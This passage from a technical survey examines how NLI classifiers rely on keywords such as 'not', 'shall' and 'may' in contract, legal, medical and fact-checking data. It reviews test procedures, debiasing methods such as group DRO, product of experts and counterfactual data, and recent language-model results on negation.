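All three explanations predict the same error on the pair in the first row, so it can't distinguish between them. The pair with "indoors" and "outdoors" uses words that are common in SNLI. If the classifier gets it right, unfamiliar names are the likely cause of the original error. The last pair distinguishes the keyword rule from both alternatives. A tester can find out whether "shall" contributes by replacing "shall be" with "is being" in both sentences and comparing the entailment scores.

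A legal conflict also isn't always a contradiction in NLI. The dataset counts an obligation and a permission for the same act as a conflict, since one clause seems to leave a choice that the other removes. In NLI, the obligation entails the permission, and the permission neither entails nor contradicts the obligation. A perfect NLI classifier would therefore never label the property tax pair a contradiction. The prototype deadlines don't contradict each other either. Delivering by May 1 also meets a deadline of June 12, so the earlier deadline entails the later one, although a lawyer would want to know that the contract contains both.

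### How contracts use "shall", "may" and "not"

Contracts also express obligations and permissions in more ways than a short list of keywords can cover. In *Agent-Specific Deontic Modality Detection in Legal Language*, Sancheti, Garimella and colleagues (2022) had annotators mark the words that express duties and rights in 7,092 sentences from 23 leases. "Shall" accounted for 44.6% of the marked expressions, but its meaning depended on the party. "Tenant shall pay the rent to the Landlord" gives the tenant an obligation and the landlord an entitlement. "Shall not" usually signals a prohibition, but "shall not be required to" means there is no obligation. About a fifth of the marked expressions, such as "agrees" and "is responsible for", contained no modal verb.

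A program that looked for a fixed list of expressions was correct in 80% of the cases where it identified a type of duty or right, but it found only 47% of the duties and rights in the text. Trained models did much better on leases, but not always on other contracts. RoBERTa-large identified every type correctly for 77% of lease sentences, 73% of rental agreement sentences and 49% of employment contract sentences.

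When Sancheti and colleagues trained the classifier with random placeholders instead of party names like "tenant", its accuracy on employment contracts rose to 65%. More than half of the drop in accuracy on those contracts therefore seems to have come from the party names, not from how the contracts use modal verbs. This task isn't NLI, but an NLI classifier could have the same problem, and a tester might wrongly blame "shall".

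ContractNLI is a more direct test of inference in contracts. Koreeda and Manning collected 607 non-disclosure agreements and labelled each one against the same 17 hypotheses. All 17 contain a modal verb, with "may" in eight, "shall" in four and "shall not" in five. Because every contract is paired with the same hypotheses, a "not" in one of them can't explain why one contract entails it and another contradicts it.

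A classifier can use a different shortcut, however, by learning the usual label for each hypothesis. Always giving that label would be right 67.4% of the time. The BERT-large version of their system, trained on the contracts, reached 87.5% accuracy, but its F1 was only 0.36 for contradiction, compared with 0.83 for entailment. Replacing the text of each hypothesis with a meaningless symbol lowered its accuracy only to 84.9%, evidently because it could learn from the training contracts what each symbol stood for. A high score on these 17 hypotheses is therefore weak evidence that a classifier would understand "may" or "shall not" in a new one.

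Contracts also often state a prohibition and then list exceptions to it. A clause might say that the recipient "shall not" disclose confidential information to anyone except its employees. Despite the "shall not", the clause entails that the recipient may share this information with employees. Koreeda and Manning call this negation by exception. The exception was in the same sentence or list item as the prohibition in 12% of all contract-hypothesis pairs, and elsewhere in the contract in 7%. The table shows their system's accuracy on the affected hypotheses, split by each hypothesis's more common and less common label.

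| Position of the exception | Common label, no exception | Common label, exception | Rarer label, no exception | Rarer label, exception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same sentence or list item | 91% | 92% | 77% | 40% |
| Elsewhere in the contract | 98% | 90% | 72% | 0% |

Exceptions reduced accuracy only slightly when the correct label was the common one, but sharply when it was the rarer one. This suggests that the system often gave a hypothesis's usual label when the clause was hard to interpret. A general tendency to answer "contradiction" after "shall not" would explain this pattern less well. However, the development set has only 61 contracts, so by a rough calculation the 40% figure is based on about nine pairs and the 0% figure on about four.

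### Where classifiers transferred well

A classifier not trained on contracts can do well on ContractNLI if it is given the relevant sentences. In *Stretching Sentence-pair NLI Models to Reason over Long Documents and Clusters*, Schuster, Chen and colleagues (2022) trained one copy of the T5 transformer on MultiNLI alone and another on five datasets, including SNLI, MultiNLI and two fact-checking sets. They tested both first on only the sentences that annotators had marked as evidence, leaving out the neutral cases, and then on whole contracts. The table gives F1 scores, with Koreeda and Manning's BERT-large system for comparison.

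| Classifier | Trained on contracts | Contradiction, evidence only | Entailment, evidence only | Contradiction, whole contract | Entailment, whole contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Koreeda and Manning's system | Yes | 0.62 | 0.81 | 0.36 | 0.83 |
| T5, MultiNLI only | No | 0.62 | 0.88 | 0.26 | 0.55 |
| T5, five datasets | No | 0.66 | 0.90 | 0.26 | 0.57 |
| T5, five datasets and ContractNLI | Yes | 0.81 | 0.98 | 0.52 | 0.75 |

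When given only the evidence, the T5 model trained only on MultiNLI did at least as well as the older BERT system, which was trained on contracts. Contract language therefore doesn't rule out using a classifier with ordinary NLI training. But T5 is a newer and different model, so the comparison doesn't show that contract training is unnecessary, and T5 improved a lot when its training included contracts.

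The first test was also easier in a way that matters for keyword rules. Leaving out the neutral cases removes the pairs in which a "shall not" has nothing to do with the hypothesis. In a whole contract, the classifier compares the hypothesis with about 80 sentences, and most of them are irrelevant. Suppose it wrongly labels 1% of irrelevant sentences as contradictions. If these errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm per hypothesis is

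1 − 0.99⁸⁰ = 0.55

Schuster, Chen and colleagues reduced such errors by running the classifier a second time. They joined the five sentences with the highest entailment scores to the five with the highest contradiction scores and used the combined text as a new premise. The version trained on five datasets then reached an F1 of 0.40 for contradiction and 0.65 for entailment, still without training on contracts. These results don't show whether "not" caused the original errors, because the paper doesn't separate sentences with negation from the rest.

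### Rewritten hypotheses in law and medicine

Large language models also do much worse when researchers rewrite the hypotheses in legal and biomedical tests. Nananukul, Zhang and colleagues reported in *LOGicalThought* (October 2025) that recent models scored between 90% and 95% on existing NLI benchmarks with simple prompts. They then had GPT-4o rewrite hypotheses from a tax law benchmark, a clinical trial benchmark and ContractNLI to add a negation ("shall not"), a condition ("if") or an exception ("unless"). The table shows accuracy on the rewritten hypotheses, with a simple prompt and no examples.

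| Model | ContractNLI, no contract | ContractNLI, with contract | Tax law, with the law | Clinical trials, with the report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 34.0% | 44.3% | 62.8% | 61.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 38.0% | 39.0% | 65.1% | 62.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 48.6% | 62.7% | 59.4% | 69.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 32.4% | 62.6% | 61.7% | 64.0% |
| o3-mini | 42.7% | 69.9% | 61.3% | 73.5% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 54.4% | 70.1% | 65.5% | 76.0% |

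These models are from 2024 and early 2025, so the scores may understate what current ones can do. The drop from 90% or more is still large, but some of it may come from doubtful labels. One instruction was for GPT-4o to write an "unless" sentence whose exception is true according to the text, and to label it a contradiction. But when the alarm is on, "Staff may enter unless the alarm is on" grants no permission and still isn't false, so a model that answered neutral could be reading it correctly. Nananukul and colleagues checked 100 rewritten hypotheses per benchmark by hand, but they used the same definitions.

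Testing a model without the contract resembles a hypothesis-only test. DeepSeek R1 got 54.4% right this way, so it could often guess the label from the hypothesis and its general knowledge of such agreements. The rewriting may also have left clues in the wording. The paper's system, which translates the text into formal rules before the model answers, helped the smaller models most. On ContractNLI it raised Mistral 7B from 44.3% to 53.4% but left DeepSeek R1 almost unchanged, at 70.2%.

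### Cue words in fact checking

Annotators also left strong clues to the labels in FEVER, a fact-checking dataset with claims and evidence from Wikipedia, when asked to alter true claims to create false ones. The labels are "supports", "refutes" and "not enough information", which correspond to entailment, contradiction and neutral. Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models*, found that 83% of the occurrences of "did not" in the training claims were in refuted claims. The figure was 88% for "failed to" and "unable to". BERT predicted 61.7% of the labels correctly from the claims alone, compared with 33.3% for guessing.

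Other fact-checking data may not contain the same clues. According to *Elastic weight consolidation for better bias inoculation* (2020), the problem is worse in FEVER than in datasets of naturally occurring claims, because annotators made up FEVER's claims. A system trained on FEVER could therefore be biased against an honest denial, such as a company's statement that it did not sell a product.

To find out whether classifiers use the evidence, the 2019 study built a symmetric test set. For each original claim and its evidence, the researchers wrote a new claim and new evidence about a contrary fact, then combined them in all four ways, as in this reworded example:

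| Claim | Evidence | Correct label |
|---|---|---|
| Magic Johnson did not play for the Lakers. | He spent 13 seasons as the Lakers' point guard. | Refutes |
| Magic Johnson did not play for the Lakers. | The Giants were his only team. | Supports |
| Magic Johnson played for the Lakers. | He spent 13 seasons as the Lakers' point guard. | Supports |
| Magic Johnson played for the Lakers. | The Giants were his only team. | Refutes |

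In the new claim-evidence pairs, every claim appears once as supported and once as refuted, so a classifier that ignores the evidence can't exceed 50% accuracy. BERT's accuracy fell from 86.2% on FEVER's supported and refuted claims to 58.3% on these pairs. A specialized fact-checking system fell from 81.8% to 58.7%.

The drop strongly suggests that these systems made poor use of the evidence, but reliance on "did not" is only one possible reason. The invented evidence often conflicts with real facts, and BERT's pretraining data included Wikipedia. BERT might label the claim about Johnson and the Lakers as true because it has learned that he played for them. A tester could avoid this by using invented people and companies.

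### Testing a classifier before using it in a new domain

The following procedure takes a few days for most applications, and labelling is the slowest part.

1. Write down what each label means for the task. If an obligation and a permission for the same act count as a conflict, the contradiction score won't find it, so the system needs a separate check that compares the modal verbs.

2. Take a random sample of several hundred pairs from the real documents and have at least two people label them without seeing the classifier's answers. Pairs that someone has chosen for being interesting would distort the share of conflicts. Keep neutral and contradiction separate. *LegalBench* (2023) turns ContractNLI into tasks with the labels "supported" and "unsupported", and its unsupported cases mix contradicting excerpts with excerpts about other matters. A classifier that can't tell the two apart could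 still get a perfect score.

3. Count how often "not", "shall", "must" and "may" occur with each label, and repeat the calculation from the start of this section with the real figures. If the probability of contradiction given "not" is far below its value in the training data, a keyword rule would cause many false alarms.

4. Add more conflicts. If 10% of 300 pairs conflict, there are only 30 conflicts, and the 95% margin around a detection rate of 80% is about 14 percentage points either way. One source of additional conflicts is to plant them in real documents. *Better Call CLAUSE* (2025) does this for contracts with ten types of planted contradiction, which legal experts then review. For each planted conflict, the tester should make a harmless edit that uses the same keyword, so that the keyword doesn't give away the answer. Planted conflicts belong in a separate score, because they change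 the share of conflicts in the sample.

5. Run the classifier and calculate the false alarm rate separately for pairs with and without each keyword. Suppose it detects 80 of the 100 conflicts in the earlier contract example, and wrongly flags 20% of harmless pairs with "not" and 4% of the others. It would then raise about 94 false alarms, and only 46% of its warnings would be correct. If the rate were 4% for all harmless pairs, 69% would be correct.

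6. Rewrite the controlled pairs for negation and modal verbs with words from the new domain, and run them in both directions. Include its usual constructions, such as "shall not be required to" and "except" in contracts or "denied" in clinical notes. If the classifier fails, repeat the pairs with familiar names and without the keyword before blaming the keyword.

7. Compare the classifier with a keyword rule and with always giving the most common label. If the same hypotheses recur in every document, as in ContractNLI, use the most common label for each hypothesis.

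8. Test the whole system on complete documents, including the part that selects sentences. Count the false alarms per document and the conflicts it misses, and have the people who will review its warnings set limits for both before they see the results.

A passing test result applies only to the kind of document in the sample. A company that has tested a classifier on leases should test it on a new sample of employment contracts before using it on those.

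## Retraining a classifier to rely less on keywords

Retraining can weaken a keyword shortcut by changing which pairs the classifier trains on, how much each pair counts, or what information reaches the part of the network that picks the label. Nearly all published results on keywords are about negation, and retraining a classifier to rely less on modal verbs seems to be untested.

### Balancing the labels for each keyword

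Researchers usually sort MultiNLI into six groups, by label and by whether the hypothesis contains "nobody", "no", "never" or "nothing". "Not" isn't on this list, so a hypothesis with "did not" normally counts as having no negation word. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (2026) gives the size of each group in the usual training split:

| Hypothesis | Contradiction | Entailment | Neutral |
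|---|---|---|---|
| With a negation word | 11,158 | 1,521 | 1,992 |
| Without one | 57,498 | 67,376 | 66,630 |

Contradictions make up 76% of the pairs in the first row. Subsampling removes this skew by discarding pairs at random until every label in a row is as rare as the rarest one:

pairs kept per label = smallest count in the row

That leaves 1,521 pairs per label in the first row and 57,498 in the second. The developer keeps 86% of the data, but only 14% of the contradictions with a negation word. Making all six groups the same size would leave only 9,126 pairs, about 4% of the total.

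A developer can also keep all the pairs and draw from each group equally often. Each entailment with a negation word is then drawn about 44 times as often as each entailment without one, so the network may memorize the rare pairs. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) found that the choice between discarding, repeating and reweighting examples greatly affected accuracy in the worst-performing group on two image datasets.

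A classifier can be less accurate on one group of pairs than another even when the labels are balanced. Joshi and colleagues tested this with word overlap rather than negation. They trained RoBERTa-large only on pairs in which the premise contained more than 80% of the hypothesis's words, with equal numbers of each label, and tested it on pairs with less than 20% overlap. They also did the reverse. Accuracy differed a lot between the two groups, and the classifier trained on high-overlap pairs did particularly badly on low-overlap entailments. Accuracy hardly differed when they grouped pairs by exclamation marks they had added.

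Their explanation is that the groups require different knowledge. Recognizing that "It stayed cold for the whole week" entails "It stayed cold for the entire week" requires knowing that "whole" and "entire" mean the same thing, while inferring that someone who lives in northern Canada lives in a cold place requires some knowledge of geography. Ordinary subsampling is less demanding than this test, since the classifier trains on both groups. But the same problem probably affects negation, because entailments with a negation word may more often contain difficult constructions, such as double negatives. Balancing gives those pairs more influence but doesn't add new examples of them.

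### Training on the worst group

Ordinary training lowers the average loss, so a group with 1,521 pairs out of 206,175 has little effect on it. Group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO) lowers the loss of whichever group is doing worst. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, write the goal as

minimize over the parameters: the largest of L₁, L₂, …, L₆

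where L₁ to L₆ are the average losses of the six groups. Switching abruptly from one group to another would make training unstable, so their algorithm gives each group a weight q and adjusts it gradually:

1. Start with equal weights, here 1/6 each.
2. Pick a group g and a training pair from it, and compute the loss.
3. Multiply q for that group by exp(η × loss), where η is a small step size.
4. Divide all the weights by their sum, so that they add up to 1 again.
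5. Change the network's parameters to reduce the loss on that pair, with a step proportional to the group's weight.
6. Repeat from step 2.

Suppose five groups have a loss of 0.3, the sixth has a loss of 1.5, and η is 0.1. If the losses stayed the same, the sixth group's weight would grow from 17% to 69% after 20 updates per group. In practice, the sixth group's loss falls as its weight grows, and the weights shift towards other groups.

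Group DRO failed at first on BERT. A large network can fit nearly every training pair, so even the worst group's training loss falls close to zero, leaving little for group DRO to reduce. Sagawa and colleagues found that both ordinary training and group DRO reached at least 99% accuracy on the worst group's training pairs but only about 66% on its test pairs. Stopping training early solved the problem. A stronger penalty on large parameters, which worked on their image data, didn't help on MultiNLI.

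The table gives their best test results for each method. Worst-group accuracy is the lowest accuracy in any of the six groups.

| Training | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 82.8% | 66.4% |
| Equal sampling from each group | 81.2% | 64.8% |
| Group DRO | 81.4% | 77.7% |

Compared with ordinary training, group DRO raised accuracy by 11.3 points in the worst group and lowered average accuracy by 1.4 points. Equal sampling did slightly worse than ordinary training on both measures, and Sagawa and colleagues think it overemphasized the rarest group. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) reports that the worst group for ordinary classifiers tends to be neutral pairs with a negation word, which is consistent with a habit of answering "contradiction" when such a word appears. These results don't cover "not", which isn't one of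 the four negation words tested.

### Learning from a biased classifier's mistakes

Group DRO requires somebody to sort the pairs by keyword. *End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora* (Karimi Mahabadi, Belinkov and Henderson, 2019) instead uses a second classifier that receives only the hypothesis and so has to rely on clues within it. During training, the pairs that this biased classifier can label correctly have less influence on the main classifier. The developer discards the biased classifier after training.

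In the first of their two methods, product of experts, the program multiplies the two classifiers' probabilities for each label k and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

p_C(k) = p_B(k) × p_M(k) / Σⱼ p_B(j) × p_M(j)

B is the biased classifier, M is the main classifier, and C is their combination. Training adjusts only M to reduce the loss, −ln p_C(correct label).

The hypothesis "The museum was not open on Saturday" contradicts the premise "The museum was open all weekend". Suppose the biased classifier gives contradiction a probability of 0.8 and the other two labels 0.1 each, and the main classifier, early in training, gives contradiction 0.4 and the others 0.3 each. The products for the three labels are 0.32, 0.03 and 0.03, so the combined probability of contradiction is 0.32 / 0.38 = 0.84.

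The main classifier computes a score for each label before converting the scores into probabilities. The gradient, which determines how far a training step moves the correct label's score, has a simple size:

- ordinary training: 1 − p_M(correct label) = 1 − 0.40 = 0.60
- product of experts: 1 − p_C(correct label) = 1 − 0.84 = 0.16

The gradient shrinks by almost three quarters because the biased classifier has already made the combined answer nearly right. If the biased classifier were certain and correct, the gradient would be zero. If it gave every label a probability of one third, the pair would count exactly as much as in ordinary training.

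The second method, debiased focal loss, multiplies the main classifier's ordinary loss by a factor that depends on the biased one:

loss = −(1 − p_B(correct label))^γ × ln p_M(correct label)

Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues normally set γ to 2. For the museum pair the factor is 0.2² = 0.04, so the pair has little effect on training. The table adds the version in which the museum was closed, assuming that both classifiers give the same probabilities as before.

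| Premise | Correct label | Gradient, ordinary | Gradient, product of experts | Gradient, debiased focal loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The museum was open all weekend. | Contradiction | 0.60 | 0.16 | 0.02 |
| The museum was closed all weekend. | Entailment | 0.70 | 0.92 | 0.57 |

In ordinary training, the typical pair and the exception have about the same influence. The exception has nearly six times as much influence as the typical pair with product of experts, and more than twenty times as much with debiased focal loss.

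Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues tested both methods on BERT. The hard subsets contain the pairs that a hypothesis-only classifier gets wrong. The MultiNLI figures are for the mismatched development set.

| Training | SNLI, all | SNLI, hard | MultiNLI, all | MultiNLI, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90.5% | 80.5% | 84.5% | 77.6% |
| Product of experts | 90.1% | 82.2% | 84.9% | 79.2% |
| Debiased focal loss | 89.6% | 83.0% | 84.9% | 78.9% |

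The gains on hard pairs are small, at most 2.5 points, and some may come from overcorrection, since avoiding the label that the hypothesis suggests helps on these pairs. The gains were much larger on the fact-checking test, where accuracy rose from 56.5% to 66.2% with product of experts. Every claim in that test appears once as supported and once as refuted, so neither the suggested label nor its opposite is a good guess.

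Debiasing can greatly reduce a weaker main classifier's overall accuracy. Debiased focal loss raised InferSent's accuracy on SNLI's hard pairs by about four points but lowered it on the whole test set from 84.2% to 73.5%.

These methods also reduce only the shortcuts that the biased classifier can learn. BERT's accuracy on HANS, the challenge set about word overlap, fell from 61.9% to between 60% and 61% with a hypothesis-only classifier, but rose to as much as 69.3% with a biased classifier built from overlap features. A hypothesis-only classifier would likewise miss the rule of predicting contradiction when exactly one sentence is negated. To weaken that rule, the developer could give the biased classifier features that mark whether the premise and the hypothesis each contain a negation word.

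### Removing the keyword from the representation

The last layer of a classifier picks the label from a list of numbers that represents the pair, called h below. Projection tries to delete the information about the keyword from that list. Iterative null-space projection does so in rounds:

1. Train a simple linear classifier to predict from h whether the keyword is present. Its weights form a list w of the same length.
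2. Remove the part of h that points in the direction of w: h′ = h − (w·h / w·w) × w.
3. Repeat with h′ until a linear classifier can no longer detect the keyword.
4. Train a new last layer on what is left.

For example, if h is (3, 4) and w is (1, 0), then h′ is (0, 4), and any information in the first number is gone.

This is reasonable for a feature with no bearing on the label. But "not" is often necessary, meaning that replacing it would change the correct label, so deleting it should lower accuracy. Joshi and colleagues found that after about 300 rounds, most of the information about word overlap was gone and accuracy in the hardest group had fallen sharply. Removing the planted exclamation marks did little harm. For negation, covered in an appendix, accuracy held up much longer than for overlap, then dropped suddenly.

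The other methods leave information about the keyword in the representation. Mendelson and Belinkov (2021) found in *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible* that a shortcut feature was even easier to detect after debiasing. Joshi and colleagues also use overlap in their main tests, but they include negation in Appendix D. They trained a linear classifier, or probe, to detect each feature from the representation h. Compression measures how much h shortens a description of where the feature occurs, so a higher value means the feature is easier to detect.

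| Training of RoBERTa-large | Negation, probe accuracy | Negation, compression | Overlap, compression | Exclamation marks, compression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.7% | 2.6 | 3.5 | 47.6 |
| Subsampling | 87.8% | 2.6 | 3.6 | 10.2 |
| Product of experts | 88.9% | 2.8 | 4.2 | 42.9 |
| Debiased focal loss | 89.2% | 2.9 | 3.9 | 48.5 |
| Group DRO | 89.8% | 2.8 | 4.7 | 14.7 |

Negation was at least as easy to detect after every kind of debiasing as before it. I wouldn't make much of the small increases, but negation clearly didn't disappear. Joshi and colleagues argue that we should expect this, since a classifier that has learned how "not" combines with other words still has to represent it. Detecting "not" in a retrained classifier with a probe is therefore no evidence that the retraining failed, and the controlled pairs are a better test of whether it did.

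### Recent results for the worst group

Work from 2025 and 2026 doesn't clearly improve on the 77.7% that group DRO reached in 2019. *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) compares that figure with 74.7% for deep feature reweighting (DFR). DFR trains a classifier normally and then retrains only the last layer on a small set with equal-sized groups, so it needs far fewer pairs sorted by keyword.

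Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness*, add two terms to the loss of the worst group:

total loss = worst-group loss + λ₁ × S − λ₂ × C

S measures how strongly the last layer relies on differences between pairs that have the same label when only one contains the keyword. C measures how strongly it relies on differences between labels when the keyword's presence is the same. The penalty applies only to differences that remain between pairs with the same label, so unlike projection, it can leave "not" available for working out the label. Park and colleagues report that their method, SCER, beats group DRO with early stopping by 4.4 points on MultiNLI. They add that most methods have trouble scoring above the low 70s, so their version of group DRO probably scored well below 77.7%.

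In August 2026 Ravuru and Srivastava compared several methods on the negation groups, using BERT:

| Training | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 62.1% |
| Product of experts | 71.3% |
| SCER | 73.9% |
| DFR | 37.9% |
| LEACE, a newer projection method | 35.2% |

RoBERTa scored 71.3% with ordinary training and 77.0% with the best method, so switching from BERT to RoBERTa helped about as much as training BERT with product of experts. The worst group, neutral pairs with a negation word, has only 87 test pairs, so the 95% margin is about ten points either way, too wide to rank SCER and product of experts. LEACE and DFR scored lowest. LEACE's score is close to guessing, as we'd expect if it removes information the classifier needs. DFR's low score is harder to explain, since it scored 74.7% in the other comparison. Ravuru and Srivastava balanced the data for many automatically discovered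 patterns at once, which may have left the last layer poorly suited to these groups.

### Writing new pairs instead of discarding old ones

Counterfactual data consists of existing pairs edited, usually to change the correct label. When the keyword is in the hypothesis, the most useful edit is to keep the hypothesis and rewrite the premise. If every hypothesis appears with three premises, one for each label, no word in the hypothesis can predict the label. The museum sentence would need only one more premise, such as "The museum sells postcards," to form a neutral pair.

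Editing can also create new skews. Gardner and colleagues analyze edited data on its own, for a task with two labels. In a simplified version of their argument, a word goes with one label in a share p of the original examples, and an edit changes the label with probability s. The word's new share is

p′ = p(1 − s) + (1 − p)s

If p is 0.67 and every edit changes the label, p′ is 0.33, so the skew reverses. It disappears from the edited examples only if s is 0.5, so Gardner and colleagues recommend edits that change the label about half the time, though they stress that their proof needs unrealistic assumptions about independence. A developer who trains on the originals and the edits together can change every label, because 0.67 and 0.33 average to 0.5.

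Their evidence comes from two existing sets of edits. In BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, 43% of the edits involving a typical word changed the label, and almost no word in the edited questions had a significant skew. In a set of film reviews, every edit changed the label, and the edited reviews were about as skewed as the originals.

Better-balanced data doesn't guarantee a better classifier. Gardner and colleagues cite Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020), who found that classifiers trained on SNLI with counterfactual pairs generalized no better than those trained on SNLI without them. Automatic edits have also helped little. Nguyen (2023), in *Dissecting vocabulary biases datasets through statistical testing and automated data augmentation*, used a program to replace letters or words in SNLI hypotheses in five ways. The best of these raised accuracy from 88.3% to 89.0%, and another lowered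 the hypothesis-only score from 69.4% to 68.2%. The program didn't target the words that predict labels, so its edits were unlikely to reduce those words' influence.

### Why filtering can create a new artifact

Some developers delete the pairs that a hypothesis-only classifier labels correctly. Gururangan and colleagues warn that this can replace one artifact with another. If they remove every contradiction that contains "no", the word remains only in entailments and neutral pairs, and a classifier can learn that "no" rules out contradiction.

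Deleting all 11,158 MultiNLI contradictions with one of the four negation words would leave 3,513 pairs with such a word, none of them contradictions. The labels for these pairs would still be badly unbalanced, because the share of contradictions would fall from 76% to zero, and a balanced share is one third. A classifier can also learn real facts from easy pairs, such as that a dog is an animal. Gururangan and colleagues suggest balancing artifacts across the labels instead of eliminating them.

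A word like "nobody" is harder to handle because it appears almost only in contradictions in SNLI. Gardner and colleagues point out that filtering could remove it from the data altogether. But filtering can work if it doesn't target one label. They examined SNLI pairs that another method had selected because a classifier's predictions for them varied during training. After they balanced the labels, this subset had far fewer words skewed toward one label than a random sample of the same size.

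Schwartz and Stanovsky argue that perfect balance isn't worth pursuing even where it is possible. They used toy reviews to show that balancing single words isn't enough, but that also balancing combinations of words can leave a model nothing to learn. For example, if the label is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1, only the combination of inputs predicts the label.

Schwartz and Stanovsky also think that some correlations are useful as defaults. People are usually happy to receive a gift, and an elephant is usually taller than a zebra. A reader who knows nothing else should assume both, and a perfectly balanced dataset would not teach these defaults. This matters for NLI because the correct label depends on what a careful reader would infer. The argument is less persuasive for "not", because an NLI classifier always has a premise and so doesn't need a default answer for a negated hypothesis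 alone. They also accept that balancing can weaken some spurious correlations and improve generalization.

### Extra pre-training on negation

The methods so far change how a classifier learns from NLI pairs. Tan and Blanco instead gave models extra training on ordinary text beforehand. The model reads a Wikipedia sentence and predicts whether the next one contains a negation. For example, "The room was extremely hot and crowded" might be followed by "Everyone felt uncomfortable inside." Their training set has about 1.7 million examples, divided equally among affixal negations such as "unhappy" and "careless", single words such as "not", and phrases such as "no longer".

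Training on affixal negation helped most on CondaQA, the reading questions about negated statements, where RoBERTa-large rose from 54.1% to 68.0%. But a control version trained on affirmative text, with no negation task, reached 63.9%, so about ten of the fourteen points may have come from extra training in general. BERT-large gained only 3.3 points from affixal negation, but nothing from the control training.

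For NLI, Tan and Blanco then fine-tuned the models on SNLI and tested them on the negated part of MoNLI and on ScoNe, both of which test how negation affects entailment between sentences with general and specific nouns.

| Extra pre-training | BERT-large, MoNLI | BERT-large, ScoNe | RoBERTa-large, MoNLI | RoBERTa-large, ScoNe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.0% | 62.8% | 6.0% | 64.4% |
| Affixal | 8.0% | 63.3% | 14.0% | 61.7% |
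| Single words | 6.0% | 64.6% | 7.0% | 64.3% |
| Phrases | 7.5% | 64.6% | 21.5% | 64.6% |
| All three | 19.5% | 64.5% | 4.5% | 64.3% |

Affixal negation had no consistent advantage. It more than doubled RoBERTa's MoNLI score but lowered its ScoNe score. Even the best MoNLI score, 21.5%, is far below the 50% expected from guessing, so the classifier was still mostly ignoring "not". Training on all three types produced BERT's highest MoNLI score and RoBERTa's lowest, which suggests much of the variation is noise. Training on a modest number of pairs in which negation reverses the label worked far better, as the near-perfect scores after fine-tuning on ScoNe showed.

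### Naming the keyword in advance

The methods differ in how much the developer has to know about the shortcut beforehand.

| Method | What the developer has to specify |
|---|---|
| Subsampling, group DRO, SCER | A list of keywords |
| DFR | A list of keywords, for a small set of pairs |
| Projection | The feature to remove |
| Product of experts, debiased focal loss | A type of biased classifier, such as hypothesis-only |
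| Counterfactual data | Nothing, if every hypothesis gets a premise for each label |
| Pre-training on negation | A list of negation expressions |

Ravuru and Srivastava partly automate the first step. Their system uses a language model to propose patterns as short programs, then runs those programs on the training data to sort the pairs into groups. This raised accuracy on HANS by up to 12.6 points.

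The usual MultiNLI groups aren't based on modal verbs, and the studies of product of experts and debiased focal loss don't report separate scores for pairs with modal verbs. A hypothesis-only classifier would learn to use "may" if the word predicted a label, so those two methods should reduce the main classifier's reliance on it even if the developer hasn't identified the word. To target modal verbs directly, a developer could form a group for each combination of verb and label, treating "may" and "may not" separately.

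Subsampling would often leave too little data, though. In the hypotheses that Mistral 7B wrote, "may" occurs 3,815 times, and 98% of those occurrences are labeled neutral, so only about 76 have another label. If those split evenly between entailment and contradiction, balancing would leave about 114 examples of "may". Writing new premises for the existing hypotheses would keep all 3,815 occurrences, but somebody would have to check that each new premise makes clear whether "may" expresses permission or possibility.

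## Using a large language model instead

Instead of retraining a classifier, a developer can prompt a large language model for the label. These models learn mostly from ordinary text rather than from pairs that paid workers wrote to fit a label, so they should be less likely to associate "not" with contradiction. They may still do so to some extent, because their training text may include SNLI and MultiNLI, and at least one model used "not" almost only in contradictions when it wrote NLI pairs. However, most research on language models and negation is about the opposite fault, ignoring "not".

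### From GPT-3 to current models

Hasan et al. summarize two early studies from 2023. Truong et al. tested GPT-Neo, GPT-3 and InstructGPT on six negation benchmarks. The models were often insensitive to negation, and larger models were more so. Only instruction training reduced the problem. García-Ferrero et al. built a benchmark of about 400,000 sentences and found that language models relied on superficial cues. Fine-tuning helped but didn't fully solve the problem.

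Those models are several generations old, but some newer ones also ignore "not". *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (Yoon, Lim and colleagues, 2026) tested models on pairs of questions such as "What is the capital of India?" and "What is not the capital of India?" When GPT-5.6 Luna answered the first question correctly, it gave the same answer to the second 52% of the time. Claude Sonnet 5 did so 40% of the time, and six open models between 37% and 71%.

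These rates probably overstate how often the models would ignore "not" in an NLI pair. Few people ask what is not the capital of India, so a model may treat the "not" as a typo and answer the more likely question. In an NLI pair, the negation has an obvious purpose.

The same family of models did far better on logic puzzles about negation. *Not What You Meant* (Bao, Mensfelt and colleagues, 2026) tested models on sets of rules such as "A is true if B is not true" and "B is true if A is not true". Under these two rules, either A or B can be true, but not both, so whether A counts as true depends on the reading of "not". The answer is yes if one consistent possibility is enough, no if A has to be true in all of them, and undefined under a third reading. The prompt stated which reading to use. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which both reason before answering, got all 480 questions right. Three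 open models with 8 to 32 billion parameters scored between 31% and 74%, depending on the reading, so their results would have been a poor guide to the frontier models' accuracy.

In Hasan and colleagues' tests of modal inferences, mostly run without step-by-step reasoning, accuracy depended heavily on how the question was worded. Claude Opus 4.7 was right 78% of the time on questions starting "Is it incorrect that" or "Is it invalid to conclude that", but only 21% of the time on those starting "Is it not correct that" or "Is it not valid to conclude that". Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracy fell from 79% to 18%. English speakers often use "Is it not correct that" to invite agreement, and Opus answered yes to 66% of the "not" questions, compared with 10% of the others. Much of the drop may therefore come from a reasonable reading of an ambiguous question. An NLI prompt can avoid the problem by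 asking for one of the three labels.

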